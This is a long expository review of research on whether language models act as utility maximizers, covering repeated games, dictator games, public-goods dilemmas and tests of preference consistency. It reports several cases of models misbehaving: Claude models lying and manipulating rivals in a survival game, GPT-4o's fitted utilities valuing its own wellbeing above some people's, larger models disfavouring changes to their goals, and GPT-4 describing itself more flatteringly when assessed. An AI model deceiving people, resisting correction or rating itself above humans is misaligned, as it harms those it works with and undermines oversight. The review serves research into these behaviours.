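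Most models reciprocate, so their overall cooperation rates depend on their opponents. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit for tat or always defecting, and only once per combination of game and strategy. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated about 72% of the time, and those of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 about 50%. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection as it did, its rate would have been about 51%. Differences in opponents may therefore account for a little under half of the gap, though this estimate is rough because some opponents were themselves responding to how the model played. GPT-5 Nano's opponents cannot explain its low rate,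 because it hardly ever cooperated with anyone.

### Selfish moves that lose points

An asocial maximizer would sometimes cooperate in these games. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier against tit for tat. Defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, and cooperating throughout earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, the most possible against this opponent.

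Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the 32-point strategy. It usually returned cooperation until round nine and then defected in the last round of all 61 games. GPT-5 Nano looks more selfish but is a worse example of a maximizer, because its pattern resembles the 14-point strategy. Its moves match the textbook equilibrium between two players who both expect defection, but they forfeit points against someone willing to reciprocate.

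GPT-4 showed a similar mixture in an earlier experiment by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). Their prisoner's dilemma gave each player 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, and gave a lone defector 10. Against an opponent that defected in the first round and then always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. It scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving the opponent, but the pair's combined score was 100 instead of 154.

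In a second game, two players wanted to spend the evening together but preferred different activities. If both chose the same activity, the player who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. If they chose differently, neither got anything. GPT-4's opponent alternated between the two activities, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time and averaged 5 points a round, whereas alternating in step with its opponent would have earned it 8.5.

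GPT-4 could predict its opponent's alternation correctly from round five when Akata and colleagues asked it for the opponent's next move. When they asked for this prediction before each choice, GPT-4 started alternating too. Its failure to alternate without that prompt hurt both players, so neither selfishness nor generosity explains it.

These results held up when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the units and the cover story. But in the prisoner's dilemma, telling GPT-4 in one sentence of the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes led it to start cooperating again after a defection, as people do.

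### Cooperation in the last round

The last round is a better test of selfishness because the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of its 72 last rounds, while people cooperate in only 10% to 20% of theirs. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for such models, something they pursue for its own sake. But he adds that they may simply not apply backward induction to these decisions.

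The figures fit the second reading at least as well. Opus 4.6 had cooperated in 40 of the 72 games in round nine, so it treated the last round like any other. A model that follows tit for tat out of habit would produce the same numbers as one that values fairness. Asking the model separately which move earns more in the last round would help a little, because if it answers correctly and still cooperates, it isn't cooperating out of ignorance. It may still be cooperating out of habit.

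Models from the same company can also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell from 61% in round nine to 32% in round ten, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 59%.

### Companies and versions

Affonso found that which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. The four larger Claude models each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training on written principles may be responsible, but the companies differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

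Cooperation fell across successive small models from OpenAI, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose across Google's, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger models show no such trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

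*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) also found a large change between model versions. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a pot, which ends the game, or pass. In a variant that ended with an equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the larger part from the third decision onwards. A developer's next model may therefore play quite differently from its last one.

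As of early December 2026, published results from these games seem to cover only older models, with none for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. The newest relevant study, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), covers Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It tested whether models act with consideration for other AI agents, for instance by supporting an agent that expresses distress, and did not use the standard games. Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration.

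### Dividing money

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice can reflect both generosity and expectations about what the other player will do. In the dictator game, the other player has no choice to make, and most models still share. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with ten wordings of the same neutral request. The typical answer was an even split, much more generous than the 28% people give on average. In most uneven splits, the model gave away more than half. The main exception was a small Qwen model, which kept more.

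Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek model split the money evenly almost regardless of the wording, the amount or the currency. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far less consistent. It gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, while people become less generous. A stable preference about money could perhaps explain the effect of the sum, but not the effect of the currency's name.

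*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies ten open-weight models. In its version of the dictator game, the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot and so has no reason to fear rejection. The paper describes the game in three ways, with the model as one of two parties addressed as "you" and "me", as "Player A", or as an adviser to Player A. The table gives the share of the pot that seven of the models offered or recommended, as estimated from the paper's regressions.

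| | Adviser to Player A | Player A | "You" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised Player A to give away almost nothing, but gave away close to half when they were Player A. Their advice shows that they could find the most profitable offer, so a misunderstanding of the payoffs does not explain their sharing. The same model may therefore be generous with its own points but not with those of a client it acts for.

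Gemma 3 gave nothing in any version. Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses a portion. A selfish divider should split the pot evenly to avoid being left with the smaller part, and Gemma 3 offered about half. So in both games it acted as a self-regarding player would. But when Cook and colleagues assigned it personas, such as a secretary from Dallas, it usually gave something, and less if the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. Personas made little difference to the other models.

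### How averse to inequality are the models?

Cook and colleagues used their dictator games to estimate each model's aversion to unequal payoffs. Their version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula swaps alpha and beta, so alpha measures aversion to keeping more than the other player and beta measures aversion to keeping less. As before, each point given away lowers the dictator's payoff by one point and its lead by two, so the best offer is half if alpha is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5.

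Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, alpha is about 1.5 for Phi 4, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, 3.7 for OLMo 2 and only 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate it for Gemma 3 because its offers never varied. For people, they cite typical values of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters. Most of the models were therefore more averse to keeping the larger share than people typically are, whether or not Cook and colleagues reversed the letters for the human values too.

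The size of the difference is much less certain. The estimates also include a noise parameter, because a model's offers vary from one attempt to the next. Dictator offers provide only two slopes, which are how quickly a model's choices become rarer on each side of an even split, but the formula has three parameters to fit to them. For Phi 4, the estimates are an alpha of 1.5, a beta of 1.8 and noise of 0.31. An alpha of 1.0, a beta of about 0.7 and half as much noise would predict the same offers. As long as beta is not negative, Phi 4's alpha must be at least about 0.7, which is enough to conclude that it prefers an even split, but its offers do not establish that its alpha is three times that of a person.

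A model with an alpha above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible in people, would also destroy some of its own money just to reduce its lead. This would be easy to test by letting models throw points away.

### Disguising the game

The even splits often disappeared when Cook and colleagues described the same problem as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to a buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the gift in the dictator game, and the most profitable discount is zero. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and the other models generally offered smaller discounts as the descriptions became more anonymous and technical.

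One explanation is that the disguise stopped the models from recognising a famous experiment. Cook and colleagues found some support for this in the models' written reasoning. But the disguise also changed what counts as normal behaviour. Few people would expect a trader to give an institutional buyer a discount for the sake of fairness, so appropriateness theory predicts the same shift. People also give less in dictator games as social distance grows. A better disguise would hide the experiment but keep the social situation, for example by having one neighbour divide a delivery of firewood with another.

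Some models are more sensitive to such descriptions than others. van Duijn and colleagues report that the social context strongly affected GPT-3.5's choices, while GPT-4 and especially Llama 2 responded more to the structure of the game.

Cook and colleagues could also change the offers without changing the description. They compared a model's internal activity on prompts that called it "rationally optimizing" with its activity on prompts that called it "fair and equitable". Adding the difference to the model's activity during a dictator game moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to share. The comparison prompts were all about currency trading, so the models seem to represent selfishness and fairness in a way not tied to one game. This makes it less plausible that the models are only recalling particular experiments,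 but it does not show whether a model would favour selfishness or fairness in a real task.

### Cooperating when it helps nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a case in which neither a selfish player nor a generous one has any reason to cooperate. Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, an average of 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings.

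The group does better on average by reaching the target only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. If everyone pays a fair share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units unless the catastrophe happens, so the average is 36 units at a risk of 10% and 4 at a risk of 90%. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

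Groups of identical models barely responded to the risk. Of the five models tested, all except Grok 4.20 paid about the fair share at every risk above zero. A player who strongly fears losing everything might do the same, so the results at zero risk are more informative, because a payment then prevents nothing and is lost. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid at zero risk, and Grok 4.20 paid nearly all it had.

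None of the utility functions discussed so far explains these payments. A selfish player would pay nothing, and so would one who cared about the group's total. A Kantian would also pay nothing, because everyone does best if nobody pays. An inequality-averse player would not waste money to stay equal with the others unless it had the implausibly strong aversion just described. The payments look more like a habit of doing one's share when a prompt mentions a group and a target, as appropriateness theory would predict.

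Huynh and colleagues then removed the moral language from the prompt, which had called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. This had little effect, but adding that only the player's own final cash mattered had a large effect. The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

| | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, only own cash matters | 10% risk, only own cash matters | 90% risk, only own cash matters |
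|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk. When asked in a separate conversation whether paying or keeping would earn more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. But in the game, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about the same amount whatever the risk.

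Every model except Grok 4.20 adapted much more to its partners than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues had each model play alone with five scripted partners. When those partners always paid a fixed amount, that amount explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what these four models paid, and the risk explained at most 5%. However, the models played the strategy that Huynh and colleagues calculated to be most profitable in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those it happened to be the fair share. When the partners paid so much that the pool was soon full, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying almost at once, but Grok 4.20 paid another 16 units on average after the pool was full. The prompt did not display the running total, so Grok may have added it up wrongly.

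These generous habits can also be fragile. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, almost always with exactly 120 units. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

### Recalling the literature

Models may be repeating what they have read about these games, and their explanations are direct evidence of this. In a study by Cook and colleagues, Phi 4 offered 40% and explained that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is true of the ultimatum game, but it is irrelevant in a game where the proposer keeps everything if the offer is rejected. Gemma 3 made the same mistake while offering nothing, and wrote that it was betting the other player would accept something rather than nothing.

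So recall can produce either result, depending on whether a model remembers what people do or what the theory recommends. In their explanations to Affonso, GPT-5 Nano used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" nearly three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which used "fairness" over twenty times as often as GPT-5 Nano. Neutral names for the moves would not have prevented recall, because Affonso's main prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which models could recognize.

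An experimenter could separate recall from a real regard for others by inventing games with no published answer and choosing payoffs so that the textbook move, the usual human move and the generous move all differ. A model with a real regard for others should still give up points when this benefits someone, and stop when it does not. A model relying on recall should choose the move that fits the best-known game resembling the new one.

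### Giving the socially desirable answer

Training on human approval could teach a model to give answers that make a good impression. Cook and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 describes its personality more flatteringly when it detects that it is being assessed. An even split is also a safe way to make a good impression. If the prompt addresses the model as "you", the recipient may even be the user, which makes it hard to distinguish generosity from flattery.

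Flattering the recipient does not explain all the giving, though. The two Mistral Small models gave much more as Player A, when the recipient was a third party, than when the prompt used "you" and "me". They may still have been giving to look fair to whoever was reading.

An experimenter could test whether social desirability explains equal sharing by varying whether the prompt suggests that someone will judge the model's choice. One prompt could openly describe a dictator game, while another could place the division within a long, routine task, such as allocating server time between two jobs. If the model shares equally in both, social desirability becomes a less likely explanation. It is hard to rule out completely, because a model may have learned to write as if someone will always read its answer.

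### Points that buy nothing

Giving away points is generous only if the giver values them. Most prompts in these experiments do not tell the model to want a high score, so it may split the points evenly because that seems a sensible way to complete an exercise with no stated purpose. The zero-risk results support this for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose payments fell almost to zero once the prompt stated what the player wanted. But the added sentence also told them to be selfish. Huynh and colleagues did not run a version with a group goal, so they could not tell whether the models changed because they were given a goal or because that goal was selfish.

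Changing the size of the payoffs is a weaker test. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. Cooperation by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large changed with the size of the payoffs, and it also differed between English and Vietnamese. The size of the payoffs may have mattered only because larger numbers suggested a more serious kind of situation.

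Games would be more informative if models played for something they need. For example, an agent with a limited budget of computing time for its task could meet a second agent that has run out. Sharing would reduce the first agent's chance of finishing. If it shares, but shares less when sharing would reduce that chance more, it is behaving as an agent with some regard for others would. Cassel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.8, which showed more consideration for other agents when it had to give up less to help them. They warn that they could not easily tell whether it helped out of concern for the other agent.

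### From games to other situations

Economists have similar doubts about what these games measure in people. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) cites some studies that found a modest link between giving in experiments and helping in daily life, and others that found none. In Ma's dictator games, models played many personas, and their behaviour varied with the model and the wording in no clear pattern. The link between behaviour in a game and behaviour elsewhere may be weaker for a language model than for a person, or at least harder to predict.

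A survival game run by the company Kradle AI gives similar evidence. Root.cz's *Nový Claude Fable je majstrom manipulácie* describes four starving agents in a Minecraft-like world who must each cross one of four bridges. Three bridges lead to rooms with two apples each, and the fourth leads to death. One agent knows where each bridge leads. It can expect about 1.04 apples if it tells everyone the truth, 1.27 if it keeps quiet and 1.33 if it lies, for instance by sending a rival to its death.

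In the first round of tests, a Claude Sonnet model lied the most. In a later round, a Claude Fable model manipulated the other players more than any earlier model had. Grok was the most truthful, to its own disadvantage. Yet Claude Sonnet models were among the most cooperative in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas. The two studies may have used different Sonnet versions, and deceiving a rival in a fight for survival differs from defecting for points. Still, an asocial maximizer should exploit its partners in both games, and an agent with a steady concern for others should not exploit them in either.

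## Are language models' choices consistent enough to reveal a utility function?

Many language models answer short questions consistently enough for a utility function to predict their choices, at least while the wording stays the same. For some models, rewording the question or telling the model to act afraid changes the function. Choices can be consistent whether or not they are selfish.

### Fitting a utility function to paired choices

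*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to compare 500 possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Because the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers tested only a sample, concentrating on pairs of outcomes that seemed close in value.

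They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they represented each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The probability of choosing X over Y depends on the gap between the two means, divided by the square root of the summed variances. For example, if X has a mean of 1, Y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the predicted probability of choosing X is 84%. If the means are equal, it is 50%.

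The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer, appearing in under 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity. This activity therefore contains information about how the models rank outcomes, but the result does not show that the models use that information when they act.

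Forced choices cannot show whether a model's preferences are complete, because the model cannot decline a comparison. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and their utilities fit better when they counted such answers as ties. But a model that could not rank the two outcomes might give the same answers. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, like the extra $1,000 for the malaria project, would help distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome in either position.

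### Gambles and delays

Expected utility depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order, and the fit infers these distances from how often a model chooses one option over another. If a model chooses X over Y 84% of the time and X over Z 98% of the time, Z gets a lower utility than Y. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether distances inferred this way also predict how models value gambles.

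The options included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the fitted utilities are 0.8 for $100 and −0.6 for nothing. The lottery should then have a utility of 0.1, so if the model's choices imply 0.3, the error is 0.2. The average error was smaller for more capable models, including when the prompt did not state the odds. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

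Free-form answers matched the fitted utilities less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also suggest an inconsistency. They fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly afterwards. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which is worth $923 to it. If both payments are delayed by another year, they are worth $455 and $480, so it prefers the $1,200. When the year is over, it will prefer the $1,000 again. People often discount this way too, but an agent with one stable utility function would not reverse its plan just because time had passed.

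Expected utility also requires coherent beliefs, which matter most when nobody states the odds. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* uses medical diagnosis problems to identify cases in which a model's stated probabilities could not be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Suppose a model treats a patient to whom it gives a 20% chance of having a disease, but doesn't treat an otherwise identical patient to whom it gives a 60% chance. If treatment is worthwhile at 20%, it should also be worthwhile at 60%.

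### What the fitted utilities valued

Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate how much of one good a model would exchange for another. In GPT-4o's utilities, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life about ten Christian lives. Its own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. When someone asks directly, the same model may answer that it does not value one country's people over another's.

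These ratios can make a weak preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for two countries, ten lives in one are worth one life in the other when the b values differ by 2.3 × a. Suppose that a is 0.2, so the difference is 0.46, and that each utility has a variance of 0.5. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time, even though the exchange rate is ten to one. The answers also had no consequences, and it is unclear what GPT-4o's "wellbeing" would consist of.

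Taken at face value, the results make GPT-4o partly selfish but not asocial, since an asocial maximizer would trade any number of human lives for a small gain in something it valued. Larger models also tended to rate outcomes lower if those outcomes gave an AI coercive power. But compared with smaller models, they tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Omohundro's argument predicts this preference for keeping one's goals, although Mazeika and colleagues did not find that the models actively resisted changes to their values.

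### Why sampling looks like utility maximization

A language model generates text using the same mathematical form as a standard economic model of choice. At each step, the language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The softmax rule then makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/temperature), which is the noisy-choice formula with temperature in place of λ. If "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model writes "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

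Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that an agent would choose in exactly this way if it added a particular kind of random noise to each option's utility and picked the option with the highest total. Economists call this a random-utility model.

A model can satisfy this equivalence without having stable preferences, because the equivalence holds for any scores, including those of a model that favours the letter "A" whatever option it labels. Scores from a single prompt always rank the options consistently: if X scores higher than Y and Y scores higher than Z, then X scores higher than Z. But the next prompt produces new scores, which may rank the same options differently. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether scores from separate prompts are consistent with each other.

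### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A perfect score is 1 on every test except completeness.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters offered | 76% to 100% of answers |
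| Reflexivity | Chooses each letter equally often when the portfolios are identical | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
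| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's table have transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. The table lists the other, Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 0.857, although the text gives the lowest score as 0.957. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, because the test counts only triples in which the model chooses A over B and B over C. The scores also average over both orders of the options, which removes much of the effect of position.

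The order of the options strongly affected choices when the options were close. With two identical portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. But in an appendix, they also report what seven open-weight models did when the portfolios swapped places. The models never chose the same position both times when one portfolio was clearly better, but they did in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% of comparisons between portfolios that they valued about equally. Someone who controls the order of the options could therefore influence some real decisions, though mostly those where the options differ little in value by the model's own standards.

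Adding an irrelevant option had a larger effect on some models. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 roughly means that adding a third portfolio, worse than the other two, could turn an even split between those two into 94% to 6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.920, the split would become about 54% to 46%. Such shifts change which option the model prefers only if its original preference was weak.

The comparison between these two models is misleading, however. A model that chose by coin toss would score perfectly on both reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives, because neither test requires it to prefer one portfolio to another. Llama 3.1 8B's scores were about one-fortieth as sensitive to differences between portfolios as Gemma 4's, so Llama's good result partly reflects weak preferences.

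None of the six tests covers the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which concerns mixing the same lottery into two options. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition, despite the similar name. The tests therefore provide good evidence that the models rank portfolios consistently, but only limited evidence that they maximize expected utility.

### Preferences that survive rewording

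Buchanan and Foster also estimated how risk-averse each model was. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus β × (return² + standard deviation²), with return and standard deviation in percentage points. Every model had a positive β, so all were risk-averse.

Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%. The bracketed terms are 1,000 and 436, a difference of 564. The safer portfolio gives up 4 points of return, so it is better if β × 564 is more than 4, or β is above about 0.0071. The table shows the estimated β, multiplied by 1,000, for three wordings of the same request. The formula predicts that a model will choose the safer portfolio if its figure is above about 7.1.

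| | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Gemma 4's attitude to risk hardly changed across wordings, but Llama 3.1 8B was strongly risk-averse in the original wording and almost indifferent to risk in the compact list. Three of the models would switch portfolios in this example. Yet all seven had transitivity scores of at least 0.89 in every wording. A model's choices can therefore be fairly coherent within each wording but follow a different utility function from one wording to another.

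The researcher Daniel Paleka distinguishes strong preferences, which persist under reasonable changes to context, wording or framing, from weak preferences, which appear on average over many trials but flip under different conditions. The blogger lydianottingham cites this distinction in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* as a reason for growing doubtful after a year of trying to extract models' utility functions. The blogger adds that models answer partly at random. Random-utility models allow for randomness, so it is a weak objection on its own, but preferences that change with the wording are a serious problem for predicting behaviour in a new setting.

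The post suggests describing a model by its probabilities of moving from each state to the next. This description could be perfectly accurate, but it would need an entry for every possible context. A utility function summarizes many choices in a few numbers, so its usefulness depends on how many contexts one function can cover.

Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the request and placing it after long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is a strong preference. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, on which the exchange rates between lives depend, because a list that contains both an asteroid strike and a free kayak will produce a high correlation even if many neighbouring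 outcomes change places.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a similar concern about surveys of models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that a model's apparent values varied with the format of the questions, and that its agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. Researchers who test only one format may therefore mistake an effect of that format for a value of the model.

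Training can make preferences more consistent. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045 and measured a β of 0.00456 on new portfolios. When portfolios were identical, the trained model chose each almost equally often. Its coherence came from a utility function that the researchers had chosen, and they tested the model only on portfolios.

### Reasoning before answering

Models seem to satisfy the axioms more often when they can reason before answering. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found this overall in *Sparks of Rationality*, which tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence in several families of models. In the continuity test, a model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, as the chance of winning $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A coherent model should switch from the sure $20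 to the gamble only once.

This result is less impressive because the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A high score therefore shows that the model could pursue a stated goal consistently, not that it had coherent preferences of its own. The sample independence question was also easy. One option offered a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so the first was plainly better.

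A harder test would use choices in which people often violate independence. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Adding a 75% chance of getting nothing to both options in the first pair produces the second pair, so under independence the preference should not change.

Tak and colleagues gave no such goal when they offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Their main results are for Qwen3-4B, a small model. When it reasoned first, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. For example, it would take a 40% chance of $55 (worth $22 on average) over a sure $20, but would refuse a 40% chance of $45 (worth $18). Without reasoning, its choices depended much less on expected value.

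However, Qwen3-4B usually avoided unknown odds. When betting on drawing a red ball, it usually chose an urn in which half the balls were red over a second urn with an unspecified mixture. People also tend to do this, but less consistently. The choice alone does not violate expected-utility theory, because it is consistent with a belief that fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red. If the model also preferred the first urn when betting on the other colour, no single belief about the second urn could justify both choices.

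Models' prices for everyday objects were less coherent. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. All the models that Tak and colleagues tested did the reverse. If a model would pay $12 for a mug and sell it for $8, a trader could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, gaining $4 each time. These prices would make the model a money pump, like Omohundro's traveller. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have led them to state fair prices instead of bargaining for themselves.

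Telling a model to pretend to feel an emotion changed its choices greatly. Pretending to feel even mild fear made Qwen3-4B refuse every gamble, while pretending to feel anger made it accept some gambles that were worth less than the sure sum. Yet its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. In its reasoning, the model treated the emotion as part of its instructions and worked out what a frightened or angry person would choose. Appropriateness theory and the persona selection model would both predict this, but a maximizer whose goal was to follow instructions might behave the same way.

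Reasoning can increase the influence of irrelevant details. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio, the effect of an option's position grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of choosing the first of two equally good options rose from 54% to 93%. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias changed direction and favoured the second option. These models were prompted to explain their thinking, so the results may not apply to models trained extensively to reason.

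A model's written reasoning can also differ from its answer. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote that an AI might not be able to prefer either, since it could not receive money. It then wrote that it should answer "Indifferent", but chose the $30.

### Scatter in longer tasks

Most of these tests ask for one letter, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and measured whether they failed in the same way each time. They divided the error into two parts:

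error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose an agent writes a program many times, and 60% of its attempts pass a particular test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error, measured as the average squared distance from a perfect score, is 0.4. The bias is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so bias² is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is 60% of the error. If every attempt fails, all the error is bias, because the score is the same every time.

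Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts, although longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. This suggests that difficulty does not explain the whole pattern. But the researchers did not control the length of each attempt, so a model may have reasoned for longer because it was already unsure.

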